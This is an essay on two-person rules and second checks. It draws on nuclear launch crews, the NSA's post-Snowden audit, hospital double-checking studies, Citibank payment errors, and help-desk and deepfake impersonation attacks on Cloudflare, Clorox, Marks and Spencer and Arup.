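The Air Force's rule also covers maintenance, transport and other work on nuclear weapons. With few exceptions, at least two authorized people must be present. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the purpose as making sure that "a lone individual cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. It required each team member to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to detect such a procedure "promptly", so a guard who had the right clearance but didn't know how to mount a warhead would not qualify for that task.

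A later U.S. Air Force instruction (2020) lowered the stated aim slightly, to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone person to do wrong. It requires team members to intervene immediately when they see a wrong act, and to report it. Unlike Google's deployment check, it also requires the second person to understand the task.

The two-person rule requires the attention of both launch officers only in the few moments when one of them could do something terrible. One officer at a time may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the authenticators' container is unlocked, when the blast door is unsecured or when the seals on a critical panel are in doubt.

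Crews may deviate from many of the safety rules in an emergency, much as Google's engineers can use break-glass access. But they always need a valid, authenticated order to use a weapon.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

Adding more people to a two-person system may not make it safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US authorities rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned that this could backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) traced the danger to common-cause failure (he calls it common-mode error), shirking and overcompensation.

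Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of common-cause failure, the number of engines on a jet. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. Suppose each engine has a small probability p of failing during a flight, and any one working engine can keep the plane in the air. A plane with one engine crashes with probability p. With two engines, the chance that at least one fails catastrophically is about 0.8p, and the chance that both merely stop is negligible. The risk rises to about 1.2p with three engines and 1.6p with four. A second engine therefore makes the plane safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than a plane with only one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose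 two engines for the 777.

A traitor among guards is the equivalent of the burning engine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn, describes the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Her security unit kept its Sikh bodyguards after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984, and two of them shot her dead that October. Bunn and Sagan argue that organizations with carefully screened elite staff, including intelligence agencies, have reasons to keep praising their people's loyalty, and that their managers may come to believe that only other organizations have traitors.

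Unlike an engine with a backup, a guard who knows he has colleagues may shirk and leave the checking to them. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Donald Norman (2004) suspected that this happened before the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and apparently none of them noticed that some switches were upside down. Norman was guessing at the cause, since the reviewers could also have missed the fault because none of them had the right drawing.

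Overcompensation means taking more risks because a safeguard exists. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that a second O-ring backed up the first. Other scholars blame pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting known risks. Whichever explanation is right, the cold that impaired the main ring also impaired its backup.

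### Bunn's reply

The strongest response came from Bunn (2004), a decade before he and Sagan published their guide. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, he accepts that guards affect each other's performance and adds reasons for concern, such as overtired staff and rushed background checks, but points out that Sagan had assumed the size of these effects. Bunn treats Sagan's shirking figures as a model and shows how much the results depend on its form, whereas Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents them as research findings about witnesses to a crime.

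In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these values.

| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
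|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Bunn finds the first implausible because many facilities use large guard forces, and their operators evidently don't think six guards are worthless. He proposes testing this with mock attacks on real sites. He also argues that a larger guard force can help against traitors. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be fatal, but one among twenty probably would not be. A small force may also have too few people for a two-person rule. He notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

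Later work is mostly consistent with both men's arguments. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, found that backup components are rarely independent but still generally reduce the chance of failure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force. Security fell when the force hired recruits faster than it could supervise them. Shirking made the decline worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a decline. The simulation can't show that real guards behave this way, but it suggests that organizations should hire guards no faster than they can vet and supervise them.

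Sagan's argument about traitors applies most strongly when each new person gains the power to do harm alone. An extra guard has that power because he has a weapon and a way through the gate. An extra launch officer whose key must turn along with the others gains only the power to refuse. If he is a traitor, the crew loses one safeguard, but he still can't launch anything alone. A new system administrator at the NSA was much more like the guard, because he could do harm without anyone else's help.

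### What Snowden could reach

System administrators often need to open, copy and move files that they have no reason to read, which the NSA calls "privileged access". Snowden had this access, and he was also among the people who could move data to and from NSA systems on removable media such as USB drives, according to a comment by the journalist Marcy Wheeler on Schneier on Security's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from his post in Hawaii, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General.

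Accounts differ on whether Snowden also used his colleagues' passwords. Reuters reported in November 2013, citing unnamed sources, that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 co-workers to give him their logins by saying he needed them for his job. Snowden called the report wrong and denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. In February 2014, NBC News published a memo in which the NSA told Congress that one civilian employee had typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it.

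The memo supports one case, not twenty-five. Even one is a serious problem for a two-person rule in software, because if colleagues will type their passwords for an administrator who asks, the administrator can supply both approvals himself.

### The NSA's rule and its audit

General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for its administrators. That month the agency began a programme called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures against insiders. Two years later it reported to Congress that 34 were complete.

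The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit requested by Congress, examined seven measures the auditors considered especially important. They visited four sites. According to Techdirt's *Oversight Report Shows NSA Failed To Secure Its Systems*, the government released a redacted version of the report in 2017 after *The New York Times* sued for it.

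| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| New system-administration model with tiers of access | Effective |
| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial; some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective; numbers kept rising |
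| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effective; numbers kept rising |

The two-person measure in the audit controlled entry to rooms. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry, but at three of the four sites the auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and did not supervise people in the rooms closely enough. Two people could enter together, as the rule required, and one could open a rack while the other was busy elsewhere.

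A two-person rule for entering rooms also does little to stop an administrator who copies files from his desk. The monitoring and removable-media measures addressed what Snowden had done more directly, but the NSA did worse on both.

The NSA did not know how many people had Snowden's kind of access. Before the breach, staff tracked privileged users in a spreadsheet, which the agency no longer had when the auditors asked for it. The list of people who could move data had become corrupted. The NSA removed privileged access from some users in 2013 and made them reapply. It then treated the resulting count as a reduction, when it should have used that count as the starting point for one. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had "culled" its administrators. The audit credited the agency with removing access from people who didn't need it, but found no overall reduction in privileged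 users.

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. One senior NSA official told them that the agency had prioritized action over assessing specific risks, and it did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016. Staff sometimes declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

The NSA agreed with the recommendations but defended its record. It said it had acted urgently after the breach, that no tactic could eliminate insider risk, and that its progress was "a good news story". The agency did act urgently, but haste does not easily explain why racks were unlocked three years after the breach. The auditors did not choose the sites as a statistical sample, so the findings may not apply to other NSA sites.

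### A rare act and thousands of ordinary ones

A missile crew may serve for years without receiving a real launch order, so the Air Force can require two trained officers, two locks and a half-hour delay for that single act. Administrators carry out sensitive operations all day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 administrators each carry out 20 a day and that a colleague needs two minutes to check each one. The checking would take about 667 hours a day, or the full working time of about 83 people. An agency will be tempted to check less carefully, or to check only who enters the room.

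Norman added the dedicated worker to Sagan's list. This worker props open a locked door with a wastebasket because he has a job to finish. The audit gives no reason for the unlocked racks, but if technicians went back to the same rack ten times a shift, they may have left it unlocked to save time.

Monitoring a colleague is also harder for a system administrator than for a launch officer. The officer knows that his colleague must not turn a key without an authenticated order. An administrator who sees a colleague copy a large folder could be watching a theft or the weekly backup. To meet the Air Force's standard, she would need to know what job he was doing, which files it required and where the copy was going.

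Launch hardware also limits an officer who ignores the two-person rule, because he still has only one key and one pair of hands. An administrator who ignores the rule keeps all his access, unless the system blocks the operation until someone else approves it. Google's narrow tools and temporary permissions impose this block on some commands and reduce the number of operations that need a second person. The NSA's tiers of access were a step in the same direction, but the number of privileged users rose steadily once re-enrolment began and was still rising when the auditors' timeline ended in May 2016.

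## How often a second check works: hospitals and Citibank

Companies seldom publish how often their approvers refuse a request or how many bad requests they approve. Researchers have measured something similar in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The researchers watched the nurses work and counted the errors that both missed. Those errors were unintentional, as were two very large ones at Citibank. None of these cases involved an attacker, but they show how second checkers behave when the work is routine and the request comes from a colleague they trust.

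### Telling the second nurse the answer

A nurse who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has told her colleague what to expect. Researchers call this a primed check. The example is from *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organization. To check independently, the second nurse would go back to the prescription and reach her own answer first.

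In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) describe how to check a pill count independently. The second person counts the pills without knowing the first count, writes down her number, and only then compares the two. Calculations can be checked the same way. Comparing a label with a prescription is harder to make independent, because whichever the nurse reads first primes her for the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, so that the nurse is less likely to see the number she expects.

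*Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Of these, 63% required the second check to be independent, but only 26% gave any detail on how to do a check or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer told the researchers that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

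### Counting errors on the wards

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study that measured whether double-checking works or whether nurses do it. They found 13 and rated three as good quality. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

One of the good studies, in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. Nurses with time for a second check may also have had time to be careful, so the check may not explain the whole reduction. Another good study measured only whether nurses followed the procedure. The third was a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mock patient, and the researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Among pairs whose drug required a double check, all caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the other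 pairs, and 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9%. Koyama and colleagues count this as no significant association, but the trial was very small and its results point towards a benefit. The two groups also handled different drugs, which makes the comparison less reliable.

The results of two trials on real wards also tended to favour double-checking, but their error counts were unreliable. In one, nurses who double-checked insulin reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for the other group's errors. This difference makes double-checking look better, since people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

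Johanna Westbrook, a co-author of the review, then led a much larger study, which she summarizes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026). Her team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a Sydney hospital. Observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' charts.

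The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, and its policy included a flow chart of who should do what.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor who counted second checks would have found this hospital highly compliant. Yet the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. The team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for bad timing. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a plausible range from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit. The required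 group included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The error rate was 29 per 100 with a check and 37 without. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. One possible explanation for the lower error rate is that a nurse who asks because she is unsure gets more attention than one who asks because the policy requires it.

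The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which came to about 133 hours of nursing a day across the 340-bed hospital. An American children's intensive care unit tried dropping the second-check requirement for high-risk drugs, and Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024) summarizes the result as no effect on reported medication events. This is only partly reassuring, because staff report a small part of the errors they make.

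### Enforcing independence

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a trial that required nurses to check independently. In two-hour simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. The last column of the table shows what two fully independent checkers would be calculated to catch if each missed errors as often as a nurse working alone. Across all nurses, one working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two independent checkers would both miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11.4%.

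| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught by a pair | Expected if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

A second checker gave experienced nurses most of the calculated benefit. Less experienced nurses got no measurable benefit, and the apparent drop from 73% to 67% could be chance. Some of the shortfall may come from errors that were hard for anybody to spot. But the less experienced nurses also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when going first in a pair. Psychologists call this social loafing, which is much like the shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

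Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure presumably describes each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors. The better argument for her position is that nurses overwhelmingly told her team they could not do independent checks on a busy ward. A five-year research programme in England is developing a safe way for one nurse to check alone and will test whether it saves money without harming patients (Halligan, 2025).

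### What a second person can catch

ISMP still defends independent checks, as long as hospitals reserve them for the most dangerous tasks. It cites studies of pharmacy work, not bedside care, in which the checks caught 95% of errors. That would reduce an error rate of one in ten to one in 200.

The 95% figure also depends on the kind of error. A colleague who recalculates a dose will rarely repeat the first nurse's arithmetic mistake, but may confuse two drugs in nearly identical packages just as the first nurse did. This is a common-cause failure, and independent checking is much less effective against it.

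Pfeiffer and colleagues make another distinction that helps explain the simulation with the mock patient. A nurse could find the wrong drug just by comparing a label with an order, but to find the wrong dose she had to know enough to see that the order itself was wrong for the patient's weight. They call the second task a plausibility review, and suspect that people do it badly in the middle of a mechanical comparison. An accounts clerk who matches a payment to a forged invoice faces the same problem.

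Telling checkers exactly what to look at can help a great deal. In one experiment that ISMP cites, nurses with a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, and nurses whose checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity caught 80%. But checkers can miss an error even in the step they check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were present when nurses double-checked, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

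Hospitals also use second checks against deliberate theft. All 82 of the English policies required one for controlled drugs such as opioids, which staff sometimes steal. Staff could also take leftover drugs, so a colleague witnesses their disposal. *Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals* covers 55 such disposals at one centre. In 21 of them, the person holding the drug showed the witness neither the label nor the volume, though the record would still contain two names. Even a witness who sees the label and volume can't tell whether a thief has replaced a clear drug with water.

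### How three people approved $900 million

In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank had to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. Instead it sent them about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, which paid off the loan three years early.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay the interest alone. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the case, found that staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled principal, front and fund, but they entered it only in the principal field.

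Citibank required three people to approve a payment of this size. A contractor in India entered it, a second contractor there checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed the principal field was enough, contrary to the bank's manual. The request to the manager already stated that the principal was set to go to the wash account, and he replied that it looked good.

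Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, which was expected because the interest was supposed to leave. The warning did not give the amount, so it looked the same for $7.8 million as for $900 million. Each approver could see the instructions, but none saw a plain statement of the total about to be sent. More approvers with the same training and the same screen would probably have approved the payment too. An approver who saw only the total could have objected without knowing anything about Flexcube.

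Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled in 2021 that they could. He thought they could reasonably have assumed that a bank like Citibank would not make such a mistake. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022. The 2021 ruling would have cost Citibank $500 million if it had stood, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a case page with later updates, lists settlements with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022.

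### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion, more than thirty times the group's total assets. One employee entered the payment and a second official checked it, and neither noticed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). The *Financial Times*, which first reported the error, said staff were using a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with fifteen zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete.

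Unlike the Revlon approvers, these two could see the wrong number. They may have been looking at something else, such as the account details, or trusting each other. A third employee caught the error an hour and a half after the payment posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. This employee used a different source of information instead of rereading the request, so the check was independent in a way that the second official's apparently was not.

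Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. Shibu (2025), in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, reports that the bank said such a large payment would not have gone through anyway. That is believable for $81 trillion, but a wrong amount of ordinary size might neither exceed an automatic limit nor stand out in the balances.

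### When the error is deliberate

An attacker can exploit all of these habits without creating them. He benefits if the second approver relies on the first, or if everyone misunderstands the same screen. The detection rates are probably too optimistic for security. The nurses in the 2026 trial had roughly one chance to catch an error for every two doses, which would keep anyone alert, whereas a payments clerk may see one fraudulent request in several years.

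Honest errors also happen at random, whereas an attacker can choose when to act. The Sydney nurses were less likely to complete required checks on weekdays than at weekends, perhaps because they were busier. A thief who knows the office can wait for the last hour before a deadline, and an insider can often choose which colleague to ask for the check. Either can also choose a believable amount and move the money on before anyone looks at the balances.

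Most importantly, a fraudster shapes what the checker sees. The nurse with the insulin primes her colleague by accident, but the fraudster deliberately supplies a false answer and documents that support it. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 even falsified the approval screen.

A bank can expose someone impersonating a customer by calling the customer on a number it already holds. That call would not have caught Citibank's honest mistake, because the request was genuine. Revlon would have confirmed that the interest was due, and the error in Flexcube would have remained.

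## Impersonated employees and executives: Cloudflare, Clorox, Marks and Spencer, and Arup

In the summer of 2022, a group of attackers sent text messages to staff at many technology companies, posing as each company's IT department. A typical message told the employee that her password had expired and linked to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers obtained passwords this way from some employees at Twilio, which sends texts and phone calls for other businesses, and at Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. They got into Twilio but not Cloudflare.

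### The same trick at two companies

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of messages sent to current and former employees starting in mid-July. The attackers used the stolen credentials to open internal administrative tools and accessed the data of 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. They also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that generates login codes, which presumably let them generate those users' codes. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorized activity on 9 August. It believes the same group phoned an employee in June and talked them into giving up their credentials.

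The damage spread beyond Twilio's own accounts. Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, used Twilio as one of two services for texting one-time codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* says the company switched to the other service after learning that the attackers had reached data relevant to Okta.

At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received the message within one minute on 20 July. The attackers had registered the domain cloudflare-okta.com less than 40 minutes earlier, so the company's monitoring for lookalike domains had not yet detected it, according to Cloudflare (2022). Three employees entered their usernames and passwords. The attackers tried these on the real login page but could not log in, because Cloudflare requires a physical security key for every application.

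Three out of 76 is about 4%, a respectable result for the staff. But if each person has a 4% chance of falling for a message, an attacker who texts 76 people has about a 95% chance of getting at least one password. Training would have to cut each person's failure rate to about 0.14%, nearly thirty times lower, to reduce the attacker's chance to 10%.

Cloudflare's staff also began reporting the messages to the security team within about a minute, helped by a policy of never discouraging false alarms. The company did not reprimand the three employees who fell for the trick. Even so, it did not reset their passwords until 47 minutes after the first texts arrived. If Cloudflare had not required security keys, the attackers could have been inside its systems for most of that time.

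### Why a key defeats a fake page and a code does not

Many companies ask for a one-time code after the password, either by text message or from an app. Cloudflare worked out how the fake page would have got around this:

1. The employee types her username and password into the fake page.
2. The page forwards them at once to the attacker through the messaging service Telegram.
3. The attacker enters them on the real page, which asks for a code.
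4. The fake page asks the employee for the code, and she types it in.
5. The attacker enters the code on the real page before it expires.

The code is genuine, and the real site has no way of knowing that the employee typed it somewhere else first.

Cloudflare's keys follow a standard called FIDO2. When an employee registers a key with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. The private number stays inside the key, and the site stores the public one. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the open page, and the key uses its private number to sign the challenge and the address together. The site checks the signature with the public number and confirms that the signed address is its own.

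An attacker can relay the real site's challenge to his fake page, but the employee's browser detects that the page's address is cloudflare-okta.com and does not let it request a signature for the real site's address. The key also holds no private number for the fake address. If a faulty browser let the key sign anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Security engineers call this origin binding. The employee can be completely fooled without giving the attacker anything he can use, because the browser compares the addresses for her.

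Cloudflare's logs showed login attempts that used correct passwords but failed at the security key, which is fairly direct evidence that the keys stopped the attackers. Still, comparing two companies is not a controlled experiment, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits for its protection. Twilio does not say what second factor its employees were using, but it gave all of them FIDO2 keys afterwards.

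As at Google, a security key does not protect an employee whose computer the attacker controls. The attack on Cloudflare was meant to end with the employee downloading AnyDesk, a program for operating a computer remotely. No Cloudflare employee reached that step, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation.

People also lose their keys, so every company needs some way to let in an employee who doesn't have one.

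### Clorox: asking the help desk

Okta's *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* describes attackers who phone a company's IT help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a password reset. They then register their own device as the account's second factor, so later login prompts go to that device.

Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, paid the IT-services company Cognizant to run its help desk. On 11 August 2023 someone phoned the help desk and asked for a password. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the calls in detail, based on Clorox's July 2025 complaint against Cognizant. The complaint contains one side's allegations, though Clorox has recordings.

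| Request | Help desk's alleged response |
|---|---|
| Reset an employee's Okta password | Told the caller to connect to the company's VPN first |
| Caller had no VPN password either | Reset both passwords |
| Microsoft multi-factor login "not working" | Reset it |
| Second call: reset the Microsoft factor again | Reset it |
| Third call: reset the Okta credentials again | Reset them |
| Change the phone number that receives login codes | Changed it |
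| Two more calls, posing as an employee in IT security | Reset that employee's Okta and Microsoft factors |

According to Clorox, no agent ever checked who was calling. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one agent's reply to a caller who couldn't connect: "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

The second employee's account had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but it still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Its sales volume fell 6% over the next six months. The company says it spent $49 million on repairs and puts its total damages at $380 million. It has recovered $100 million from insurers. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to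 Scattered Spider, a loose group known for this kind of impersonation, but no group has claimed responsibility.

Cognizant blames Clorox. In CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant spokesman Jeff DeMarrais called Clorox's internal security "inept". He said Clorox had hired Cognizant for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that Cognizant did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead.

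The contract capped damages except in cases of gross negligence, so it matters a great deal whether a password reset is a clerical task. The court treated resets as critical security functions, according to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*. That seems right, because an agent who can reset any login can give a stranger access to any user's account.

Cognizant is partly right, though, because Clorox's written procedure was also weak. From January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the manager's name and the employee's account username. An attacker can often find the manager's name on LinkedIn and guess the username from the company's usual pattern, so a caller who had done an hour's research might well have passed.

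The procedure also required emails to the employee and her manager after a reset. The manager's email was the best safeguard because the caller had no obvious way to intercept it. Clorox says the agent sent neither. The software apparently didn't prevent agents from skipping steps, and the NSA's rules for its machine rooms had the same problem.

### Marks and Spencer

Marks and Spencer (M&S), the British food and clothing retailer, suffered a similar deception in 2025. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, its chairman, Archie Norman, said the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they posed as a particular person, whose details they had, and that their entry partly involved a third party. Press reports described a call to an outsourced help desk, which would fit his account.

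M&S noticed the intruders two days later. Norman said the company had two-factor login and had trebled its cybersecurity staff to 80 over two or three years. But about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and an attacker needed to fool only one of them. Norman admitted that a mixture of old and new systems made it harder to isolate one part of the network from another. The company shut down many of its systems to contain the attack.

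M&S took no online clothing and home orders from late April to early June. Norman estimated that each week offline cost roughly £10 million in profit. Online sales in that division fell 42.9% over the half-year, according to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025).

Norman expected the attack to reduce profit by about £300 million before insurance, and the final accounts suggest he was close. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit falling by about £210 million, from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The lower figure includes £100 million of insurance money, without which the drop would have been about £310 million. Part of the drop came from a new packaging levy and higher payroll taxes, which cost the company more than £50 million in the first half alone. But adjusted profit excludes a further £131.3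 million that M&S spent responding to the incident.

### A reset procedure that holds

A help desk can reset logins safely if the caller's own words never settle the matter.

The agent should first hang up and call the employee at the number in the company's records. That number must have been there for some time, say 30 days, and changing it must require the same checks as a reset. Otherwise an attacker can have the number changed, as the Clorox caller did.

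The agent should then contact the employee's manager through the company directory, and the manager should speak to the employee before confirming. A caller who knows the manager's name has proved very little. The agent also has to avoid suggesting the answer to the manager. Asking "Anna has lost her key, is that right?" encourages the manager to say yes, as the nurse with the insulin syringe encouraged a yes.

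The new login then has to wait, perhaps a day, before it can open anything sensitive. The system alerts the employee's existing devices and her manager, and either person can cancel the login. The same kind of time lock gives other missile crews half an hour to block a launch.

Administrators and security staff need stricter rules because their accounts give access to everyone else's. A company could refuse to reset their credentials by phone and require them to show identification in person, with a second administrator approving the change.

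| Check | Effect on the Clorox caller | How a better attacker might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a number on file | The real employee answers | Hijack her number through the phone company |
| Manager's confirmation | The manager learns that she never asked | Impersonate her to the manager as well |
| Waiting period with alerts | She cancels the reset | Strike while she is on a long flight |
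| In-person reset for administrators | The IT security account stays closed | Bribe or deceive the staff at the desk |

The reset software should enforce these steps by refusing to issue a new password until the agent has recorded each one. Agents at a contractor's call centre may spend all day talking to people they have never met, and it is unrealistic to expect every agent to resist a plausible caller in a hurry.

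The delay is annoying for an honest employee with a deadline, but companies can spare most people from it by issuing two keys at the start, one to carry and one to keep at home. The labour is affordable. If a company with 10,000 employees handled one reset per person per year, and each call took ten extra minutes, the checks would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

### The Arup video meeting

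An impostor can also skip the login system and ask an employee for money. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The email invited him to a video meeting about a confidential transaction, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature that doesn't name the firm.

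*Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) reports that the employee's doubts faded when he saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues on screen. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* puts the number of other staff in the meeting at four to six. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The police told reporters that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

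The police believe the fraudsters recorded the meeting in advance, so there was no real interaction. The fake executive gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The Macao Government's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam* reports that the fraud came to light only when staff contacted headquarters.

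Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. They did not need to, because a real employee sent the money using his own access, which zero trust would have allowed. He made 15 transfers averaging US$1.7 million each, and a phone call to the real executive before any of them would probably have ended the fraud.

### Several faces, one channel

The employee seems to have treated each familiar face as further evidence that the meeting was genuine. An example with invented numbers illustrates why this was reasonable but wrong. Suppose he first thinks the request is equally likely to be real or fraudulent, and that a fraudster would have a 50% chance of faking a convincing face. Seeing the chief financial officer should lower his estimate of fraud from 50% to 33%. If each of four colleagues were an independent test of the same kind, seeing all five people would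 lower it to about 3%.

But somebody who can fake one face from YouTube clips can fake five with a little more work. After the first face, the other four give the employee almost no further evidence, so his estimate should stay near 33%. This is a common-cause failure, as when three approvers read the same forged document.

The fraudster also supplied the email, the meeting link and the instant messages, so one person controlled what looked like three channels. For out-of-band verification, the employee could have called the chief financial officer at the number in Arup's directory. A colleague sitting next to him in Hong Kong would have been a better second check than any number of people on the screen, provided she made the call herself instead of watching the same video.

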